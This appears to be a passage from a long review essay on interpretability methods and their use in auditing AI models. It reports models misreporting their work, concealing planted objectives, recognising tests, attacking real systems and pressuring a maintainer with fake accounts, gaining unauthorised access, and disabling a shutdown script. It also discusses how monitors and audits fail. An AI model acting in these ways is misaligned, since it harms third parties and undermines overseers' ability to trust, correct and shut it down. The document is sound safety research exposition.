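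The reconstruction is also imperfect for the concepts a dictionary does cover. In the one-layer model, running the model on the rebuilt activations preserved 79 per cent of the MLP layer's contribution to its predictions, and the largest dictionary raised this to 94.5 per cent. Such percentages can overstate the quality of the reconstruction, because the last small reductions in loss take the most computation to achieve in training. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and ran the model on the reconstruction. It predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training computation.

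Templeton and colleagues had no list of the model's true features to check their autoencoders against. They could measure how well the autoencoders minimised the loss, but they admitted that the loss was only a stand-in for what they wanted.

### Tracing Dallas to Austin

An autoencoder can identify which features are active, but it doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Anthropic's team studied those links with a related network called a transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it reads, whereas a transcoder reads an MLP layer's input and predicts its output. It can therefore stand in for the layer, with features in place of neurons. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.

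The original model with its MLP layers swapped out in this way is called the replacement model. To study one prompt, the researchers freeze the attention weights at the values they had in the original and add "error nodes", which make up whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the final output matches exactly. The effect of one feature on another is then simply its strength multiplied by the weight between them. If a feature for Texas has strength 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 1 to that feature's input, and the contributions of all the earlier features and error nodes add up to the total. (The numbers are invented.)

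An attribution graph shows the features as points and their effects as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software discards the least important parts. It typically removes nine tenths of the points while losing a fifth of the explanation.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features across all its layers. When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph shows that it both worked out the state and used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features for naming a capital city, and these combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin". A second path goes directly from Dallas to Austin.

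The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. The team then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is convincing evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain the change to Sacramento.

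A less predictable finding was that Haiku sometimes planned a rhyme before writing the line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word. Asked for a rhyming couplet, Haiku followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break between them, and altering those features there changed how the second line ended. The same change at any other position had no effect. The team found such planning features in about half the poems it examined.

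### Why most graphs disappoint

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgement of their own method, and they added that even their successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The method sometimes leaves out the part of the model that explains its output. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a sentence that mentions "Aunt Sally" and then says "Aunt" again. The graph correctly traced the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it didn't show how the model found it. An induction head performs that step, which the graph omits because the method treats attention weights as fixed. Anthropic's researchers could already explain this step in 2021, and they acknowledged that the new method was in this respect a kind of step backwards. Kamath and colleagues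 published a partial remedy four months later.

In other cases, error nodes dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write password-stealing software, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. This failure is worrying because people trying to get around a model's safeguards write this kind of prompt.

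A graph also omits inactive features, even though their inactivity may matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model confidently answered a question, you may need to know why those features were inactive. The team found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", which works only if you already have an idea of what to compare.

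Without error nodes to correct it, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The rate on ordinary text would probably be higher, because the test left out tokens that the original had predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement model may also reach the right answer in the wrong way. On a prompt about capitals, transcoders confined to single layers revealed Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened each other over several layers, whereas the cross-layer version collapsed this chain into a single early step. The single step is easier to read, but the original model may not work that way.

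Ameisen and colleagues measured this by making the same change to both models, with the error nodes in place, and comparing the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer. Larger dictionaries did not improve the match and may have made it slightly worse, which is discouraging because adding features was the obvious way to improve the method.

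### What it costs, and who can use it

A cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computing power to train, and its graphs are slow to read because even a pruned one often has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows. The team responds that researchers only have to train a transcoder once and can then use it to study any number of prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing attribution graphs on openly available models. Others have released ready-made transcoders. Deng and Jin used one set, Gemma Scope 2, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* to map which features are active together in two small Google models and to compare the maps with networks in the brain.

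Whether the features are worth the resources they take depends on the alternatives. Subtracting the model's activations on texts without a concept from those on texts with it also gives a direction for the concept, and takes fewer resources. Templeton and colleagues tried this with a handful of examples and usually couldn't steer Claude with the result, even where their features worked. But Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, pointed to later Anthropic work on whether a model notices it is being tested, in which simple steering did better than more complex methods. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders gave clearer graphs than neurons, but Arora and colleagues found compact neuron circuits, which need no dictionary.

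### Is this reading a model like a program?

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues compared their aim to turning a compiled program back into source code. Features are a little like variable names, which a compiled program usually lacks. An attribution graph is more like a log of what the program did in one run. Programmers can use a log to find out why something went wrong, but not to learn what the program would do with an input nobody has tried, which is what the founders most wanted to know.

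The weights between features, which stay the same for every prompt, would be the nearest thing to source code. Ameisen and colleagues found these weights harder to read than the graphs, because many of the connections were interference weights. They still worked out how a model adds small numbers. Nobody has an equivalent account of most of what a commercial model does.

By 2026 Anthropic was using the methods to debug models. In June of that year, it described the usual procedure. Researchers find a conversation in which a model did something worrying, look for the important features active in it, and then check other conversations for the same features or draw an attribution graph.

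A single reply can produce too many feature activations to read. If 100 features are active on each token, a 1,000-token reply produces 100,000 activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore averaged the residual stream over a whole reply and trained an autoencoder on the averages, which would leave about 100 activations to read. In one test, a small open model wrongly claimed that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary autoencoder's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top feature from the autoencoder trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

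Claude judged the averaged features to be the more complete description of a reply 77 per cent of the time. But they were worse for picking out the reply from a set of ten, with a success rate of 74 per cent compared with 95 per cent for the other set, because averaging blurs the details that distinguish one reply from another.

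## Can the methods find misbehaviour in models people use?

In 2019 Olah's main hope for interpretability was that a laboratory could inspect a model before release and find faults that its behaviour didn't reveal. By 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability in such audits and had traced some real faults with it. It is much less clear whether an audit would catch a capable model that was trying to hide something.

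### A model with a planted objective

Researchers testing an audit need a model with a fault they already know about. In 2025 Anthropic trained one and asked four teams to investigate it, much as Olah's group had done with altered image classifiers.

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training). Some were harmless, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, while others were harmful, such as giving lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. To win, an auditor had to discover the motive behind the odd habits, which was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their known errors.

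People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Auditors also differ in skill, so results from a few teams can't show how much each tool helps. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave the game to an AI agent, which could start afresh each time. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its features. It found the objective in 13 per cent of single runs, and 42 per cent of the time when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Its success depended on interpretability tools and the training-data search.

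However, the interpretability tool had been trained on the same data as the model, which a real auditor might not have. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that these agents could win with such a sparse autoencoder, but failed with one that had never seen the invented documents. The autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data. Such a search wouldn't help if the data behind a fault were very rare, or if no particular documents had caused it.

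*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a public copy of the model, built from Llama 3.3 70B. They note that when auditors had the original model continue a text about an assistant behaving strangely, it revealed information about reward-model biases in 11.4 per cent of attempts. At that rate, ten attempts have about a 70 per cent chance of revealing some at least once, so an auditor could learn a lot without examining the model's internals.

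This almost never worked on the copy after the researchers had trained it to resist questioning. An autoencoder trained only on the ordinary Llama model still had a feature that was active when the copy recommended films, added needless decimals or urged people to vote. But the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers weren't sure it would have helped somebody who didn't already know the answer.

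### Does looking inside work better than asking questions?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, using 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and had been trained to deny it. An AI investigator audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. The scoring was generous, because the investigator could name up to ten suspected behaviours per audit and succeeded if one of them was right.

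The investigator succeeded about 37 per cent of the time with conversation alone. The best tools raised this above 50 per cent by using a second model to write many varied prompts and giving the investigator all the replies. These tools didn't look inside the model being audited. Tools that read the model's activations helped mainly with models that were already easier to audit.

The methods did very well in a few cases. Some models quietly argued against AI regulation. In one group of these models, the investigator never discovered this behaviour through conversation, but it succeeded 88 per cent of the time with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In another group, a list of active features about AI governance pointed the investigator to the same behaviour.

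The averages partly reflect the investigator's failings. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the investigator used them only a few times, followed false leads or didn't recognise what it had found. A skilled person might get more out of the same tools.

### Simple probes

Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which take much less compute. To make a probe, researchers collect the model's activations on examples they have labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests. They fit a weight to each number in the activation vector so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. A probe can detect a property without explaining how the model computes or uses it.

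In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether each method could recognise that a user wanted help with something harmful. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Some test prompts made a harmless request about harmful text, such as asking the model to repeat it in capital letters.

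Ordinary probes were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature couldn't even separate the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probes on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team had expected features to do well on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples.

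Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This probe did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information needed for the task. The small number of features the classifiers could use was therefore only part of the problem.

The autoencoder did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless training prompts were formatted differently, a difference a probe could have relied on. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simpler methods revealed faulty data about as well. Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind study, later told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

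These results strongly support using probes to monitor known dangers. But the task suited probes because researchers could easily collect thousands of labelled examples. Nobody has thousands of examples of a capable model secretly pursuing its own aims, and a probe detects only the property researchers trained it to detect. Olah had wanted to find problems nobody had thought of, which requires a tool that suggests what an auditor should look for.

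### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's newest tool of that kind is the natural language autoencoder, which it published in May 2026. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation vector and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a few paragraphs of ordinary text.

It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only that description and tries to recover h. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

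loss = |h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))|²

A description is therefore good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the reconstruction by comparing its error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the autoencoder gives 0.3, the score is 0.7. Their scores reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, and in early experiments the text sometimes became gibberish while the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both models on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking as it read a passage. This kept the text readable, but it might also have taught the verbaliser to write whatever sounds plausible.

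The two models could also have developed a private code in which the words didn't mean what they seemed to. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information must have been in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

A more serious problem is that the descriptions contain false statements. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, mentioned a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Broad themes were right more often than details, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Auditors can catch errors about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking that way.

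Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared. The model also still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They began to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is good evidence that the method is useful, because it led the researchers to a real fault that they could confirm without relying on the descriptions.

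In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed that its reply depended more on this earlier answer than on the tool's result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

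In a training transcript that looked worse, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, but it used one and added a line saying it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading whoever was grading the task, although the model had written nothing about doing so.

The researchers repeated the planted-objective game with autoencoders trained only on general data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with the new tool and no access to the model's training data found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without the tool, the auditor succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

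That is a real improvement, but the set-up made it easier. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions included particular habits but not the motive. Somebody auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When the auditor could search the documents that had planted the objective, but not later training data, it did well without the new tool, and adding the tool didn't help.

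A success rate of 13 per cent also means that most reports are wrong. Ten independent runs would have about a 75 per cent chance of producing at least one correct report, but somebody would still have to recognise it.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. Recent Claude models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, and auditors want to know when a model suspects this but doesn't write it.

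Anthropic had studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the work that Nanda cited in favour of simple steering. The audit of Opus 4.6 also used steering. Researchers found a direction for being tested by comparing the model's activations on a prompt that described a test with those on a matching prompt that didn't. They can subtract this direction while the model works to weaken its recognition of the test and see whether it still behaves well.

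Natural language autoencoders gave researchers a way to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer in one run and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

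Such signs appeared on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions, though the model never mentioned a test in those runs. They appeared in less than 1 per cent of the ordinary conversations that Anthropic checked.

Nobody can observe what the model recognised, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurement changed when it should. It generally fell when they rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests, for example by turning a chemistry problem into a message from someone in a laboratory. The measurement also rose when they added the direction for being tested and fell when they subtracted it. Some differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern was consistent.

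The percentages themselves mean less, because the researchers examined just 50 random tokens from each reply and counted the reply if any of them showed signs of a test. If such signs appear on 1 per cent of tokens, a sample of 50 will include one only about 40 per cent of the time. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the descriptions revealed them, apparently because they took up a small part of a very long reply.

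### How much of this comes from the circuits work?

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs come directly from the programme Olah's group set out in 2020, which was to find a network's features and then work out how they connect. Natural language autoencoders are also meant to read activations, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser "a black box, non-mechanistic method". The verbaliser can't show which part of an activation led to a description, or what algorithm the model was running. Probes and steering directions can also be used without understanding a circuit.

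Anthropic's 2026 "workspace" paper introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The lens averages many such tables, taken at different positions in text, into one fixed matrix for each layer. Like the 2021 framework, it relies on linear maps that researchers can calculate from the model, but it doesn't explain the model's computation.

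Some positions give noisy results that spoil the average. In Anthropic's updates for October 2026, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as Texas in the question about Dallas. That could help an auditor, but it doesn't test whether the lens can find misbehaviour.

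The tools that are easiest to use in audits often rely least on reverse engineering. The older tools still help check them, as the attribution graph did for the rigged calculation.

### What happened when a model misbehaved

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack into a simulated network, with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), nobody was harmed.

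In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulated copies, read the model's written reasoning and asked it questions. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

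This contradiction appeared in the model's behaviour and words, which don't reveal whether it really believed its targets were simulated or was making an excuse. Evidence from inside the model might help distinguish the two, if auditors could trust it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because an auditor who accepts the excuse would have to dismiss much of what tests can reveal.

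Searching for incidents is a separate task from explaining them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. To look for more, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no other case as serious.

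A natural language autoencoder couldn't practically be run on large amounts of text, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. Describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens. Probes use little enough compute to run on far more text, but somebody has to decide in advance what they should detect.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

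An auditor needs only one convincing example to show that a model is misaligned, but has to rule out undiscovered faults to show that it is safe.

In an Anthropic experiment reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. A human auditor, helped by an AI agent that tested the models' behaviour, identified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur, but could say only that it was below 50 per cent for the other two.

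The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two, but the agent lost it when summarising thousands of them. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide their behaviour from auditors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the audit would catch a model that had.

Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that an audit finds the objective 42 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. Any objective it finds is real, but a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden objective only from 10 per cent to about 6. A clean result would lower the chance to 0.1 per cent only if the audit caught about 99 in 100 such models. An audit as good as the pooled AI agents can therefore find problems, but provides very little reassurance when it finds none.

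Nanda's essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) argues against the hope of such reassurance. Nanda once believed that only interpretability could expose a deceptive AI, because the AI could easily say what people wanted to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. He now thinks this argument applies a double standard, since it rests on the fact that behavioural tests can fail but leaves out equally deep problems with interpretability, such as superposition and the errors in its tools. He doubts that either method will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence without a breakthrough, perhaps one made by AIs doing research.

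Much of the difficulty is in showing that a model is not deceptive. Researchers who find no deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99 per cent of the model would be enough. In the LessWrong discussion of *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, one commenter suggested running only the part of a model that people understand. Another replied that existing explanations covered at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they dealt with. A third thought researchers needed to know only whether a model's level of deception was high and rising or low and falling. That would take less than a full understanding, but it would require a measurement that a deceptive model couldn't defeat.

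Nanda advises combining imperfect methods, including interpretability, reading a model's written reasoning and tempting it to misbehave. Two checks that each catch 70 per cent of deceptive models would together miss only 9 per cent if their failures were unrelated, but 30 per cent, the same as one check alone, if they failed on the same models. Nanda expects the failures to be at least partly unrelated. Researchers could test this on AuditBench by comparing which models each tool misses, although its planted behaviours may be easier to find than aims a model develops in ordinary training.

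## Has interpretability kept pace with AI, and is full reverse engineering still the aim?

In his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability", Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. But he also thought that powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

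He hoped for something like an MRI scan that would have a high probability of finding many kinds of fault, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix what they found and scan it again. Anthropic's first attribution graphs had encouraged him, but the company had found only about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of them.

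If both forecasts are right, the scan will be ready between 2030 and 2035, after powerful AI arrives. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2027, researchers would have had about two years and eight months from April 2025 to develop the scan. They would have to work almost twice as fast as the five-year estimate assumes, or nearly four times as fast as the ten-year one. The gap could be smaller, because Amodei was saying how early powerful AI might come, not when it probably would. He also pointed out that each advance makes problems easier to find, even if the scan isn't ready in time.

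Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is less demanding than the full scan, because a tool could detect most problems and still miss deception, the problem the founders most wanted to catch. The target was still ambitious, because the company's chief executive expected the full scan to take five to ten years.

### How Amodei hoped to close the gap

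Amodei's first proposal was more research. Anthropic was "doubling down" and investing in interpretability startups, and he urged Google DeepMind, OpenAI and academics to do more. He especially wanted neuroscientists to join in, since they can collect data from artificial networks far more easily than from brains.

He also wanted governments to make AI companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He didn't want governments to mandate the scans themselves, because the methods were so undeveloped that it was unclear what a law should require.

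The remaining proposal was to restrict exports of AI chips to China. Amodei thought this could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before moving on to the most powerful systems. By his own dates, two extra years would give interpretability almost enough time under the five-year estimate, but less than half the time needed under the ten-year one.

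Somebody would also have to slow down, and in a footnote Amodei called himself "quite skeptical" that even companies within democracies would do so. He compared it to trying to stop a freight train with your toe. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. So under this plan, interpretability has to produce that evidence before it can get the extra time it needs to finish. There is some hope of this, since catching one model scheming should be easier than building a scan that reliably catches every model that does.

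### What Anthropic's team changed

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed its priorities. Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on the long-term agenda of "fully understanding" neural networks, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Olah's group set out roughly the same programme in 2020. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

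One reason was that reading what models write may stop being a good way to monitor them. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or other models can check it for signs of misbehaviour. This works less well if the model does more of its thinking internally. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

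Anthropic also had to explain real incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey argued that investigations like these often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the situation influenced it. The team also wanted to anticipate how training would affect a model's alignment, a goal closer to the founders' original hopes.

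According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the announcement, Anthropic says white-box monitoring is not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. But it can already reveal problems that other monitoring misses and warn when a model's internal reasoning looks wrong.

An unreliable white-box monitor can still be useful, especially if the model often doesn't write out its plans. In an invented example, people reading a model's reasoning catch 80 per cent of misbehaviour when the model writes out its plans and 20 per cent when it doesn't. If it writes them out nine times in ten, the readers catch 74 per cent overall. If it does so only half the time, they catch 50 per cent. A white-box monitor that catches half of what the readers miss would add 13 percentage points in the first case and 25, almost twice as much, in the second.

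The monitor would be a poor main defence, partly because of false alarms. If one transcript in 100,000 contains serious misbehaviour and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 transcripts. If it catches half of all real cases, it has only an even chance of flagging the transcript that contains misbehaviour.

Sina reports that the team looks for the cause of bad behaviour by changing the context, having the model answer again, examining its activations and searching for the components responsible. AI research agents have made some early progress toward finding components linked to alignment problems.

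The team is continuing some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training to new situations. Lindsey describes part of this as studying cognition at different levels of abstraction. For instance, a study of how a model represents emotions can be informative without explaining which neurons are responsible. Anthropic describes the same change on the team's web page, writing that its early work mapped models' internal mechanisms and that it now increasingly applies its methods to real models.

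### Is the 2027 goal within reach?

Anthropic's statements about white-box monitoring make it hard to believe the 2027 goal is close. Its methods detect some problems, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to diagnose faults in Claude Opus 4.6 before release. But the goal is to detect most problems reliably, and in the planted-objective game, AI auditors with the company's newest tool and no access to the training data still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, there is up to a year left.

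Using interpretability more during training could also make it less trustworthy as a final check. In 2025 Amodei compared it to a test set, the examples researchers keep out of training to check what a model has learned. If developers train a model to do well on the test, it stops being independent evidence. He therefore warned against training production models directly on interpretability results. He also advised against using them to adjust the same training run too many times, because information about the test gradually leaks into the training.

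Suppose that 40 per cent of training runs produce a fault that the scan can detect, 10 per cent produce one that it can't, and the other half produce no fault. A company that retrains until a model passes will end up with an undetected fault about 17 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it released the first model without scanning it. But the scan can't detect any of the faults that remain, so scanning the finished model again would reveal nothing new.

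### Google DeepMind had already moved

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change on December 1, 2025, and was blunter about its reasons. Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that they were disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, their own and others'. Most existing techniques struggled when large models acted over many steps and wrote long chains of thought, which was the behaviour that now mattered.

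They replaced it with a way of choosing projects. A researcher starts with something that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests, and then finds a "proxy task", a related problem that is measurable on today's models. The researcher tries the simplest methods first and turns to complicated ones only if those fail. The team still allows open-ended exploration but aims to know within two weeks whether an idea is promising.

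Their main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero because it had become much better at recognising tests. Using only one pair of prompts, Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. In a talk the same week, Nanda said the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been "basically fucking useless" here.

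The 8 per cent is an imperfect measure of how Sonnet 4.5 behaves outside tests. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge are hard to distinguish from a real change in what the model believes about its situation. Subtracting several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to blackmail. Still, the experiment showed that the original score of zero was misleading, and it did so without reverse engineering the model.

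The team had learned a similar lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. For months it had tried to make them more accurate without using more features at once. The numbers improved, but the researchers felt they had learned little about whether the method was useful. They learned much more once they used the autoencoders for specific tasks. The autoencoders were good for coming up with explanations nobody had considered, but worse than simpler tools when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

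Sometimes the researchers didn't need to look inside the model. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the prompt said clearly that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

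This is a good argument for trying simple methods first, but it relied on a readable chain of thought. A year later, Lindsey cited the decline of that kind of evidence as a reason to improve white-box methods. DeepMind's approach permits more complicated methods when simple ones stop working, but researchers may not notice that a chain of thought has stopped being informative, especially if it still reads well.

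The two teams also disagree about how closely a goal should guide research. Lindsey told the DeepMind researchers that measurable tasks were useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. One project he supervised began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent this character. They did not look for a use, such as making the model harder to jailbreak, until after that. Nanda and his colleagues thought Lindsey's team could work this way because it had good taste in problems and early access to new models that hardly anyone had examined.

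The paper that Nanda helped write in 2021 would have had trouble meeting his DeepMind team's new standards. The team now thinks toy models and very small language models differ so much from the best models that researchers can easily end up studying quirks of the small ones. It doesn't rule out such projects, but it expects a more convincing reason for them.

### The dispute over full reverse engineering

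Researchers kept trying to reverse engineer whole models after both announcements. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability. Its *Reverse engineering* entry estimated 100 to 200 for that work and listed Olah and the researcher Leo Gao among the names.

The programme had critics long before these changes. In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued against almost every proposed way that interpretability could make AI safer. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott wrote a critique titled "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability". Nanda, Engels and colleagues, who had tried the work themselves, describe several technical obstacles.

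Modern models do their work over many steps. An agent may write thousands of tokens, each chosen partly at random, and use outside tools as it goes. An attribution graph explains the choice of a single token. Even with a perfect graph for every token, researchers would still have to work out why the agent took one course of action over another.

Another obstacle is self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers disable a component. Suppose a component adds 2 points to the score of the right answer, and when researchers remove it, later components add 1.5 points more than before. The score falls by only 0.5, and the researchers conclude that the component hardly matters. This makes ablation, one of the main ways to check an account of a circuit, less reliable.

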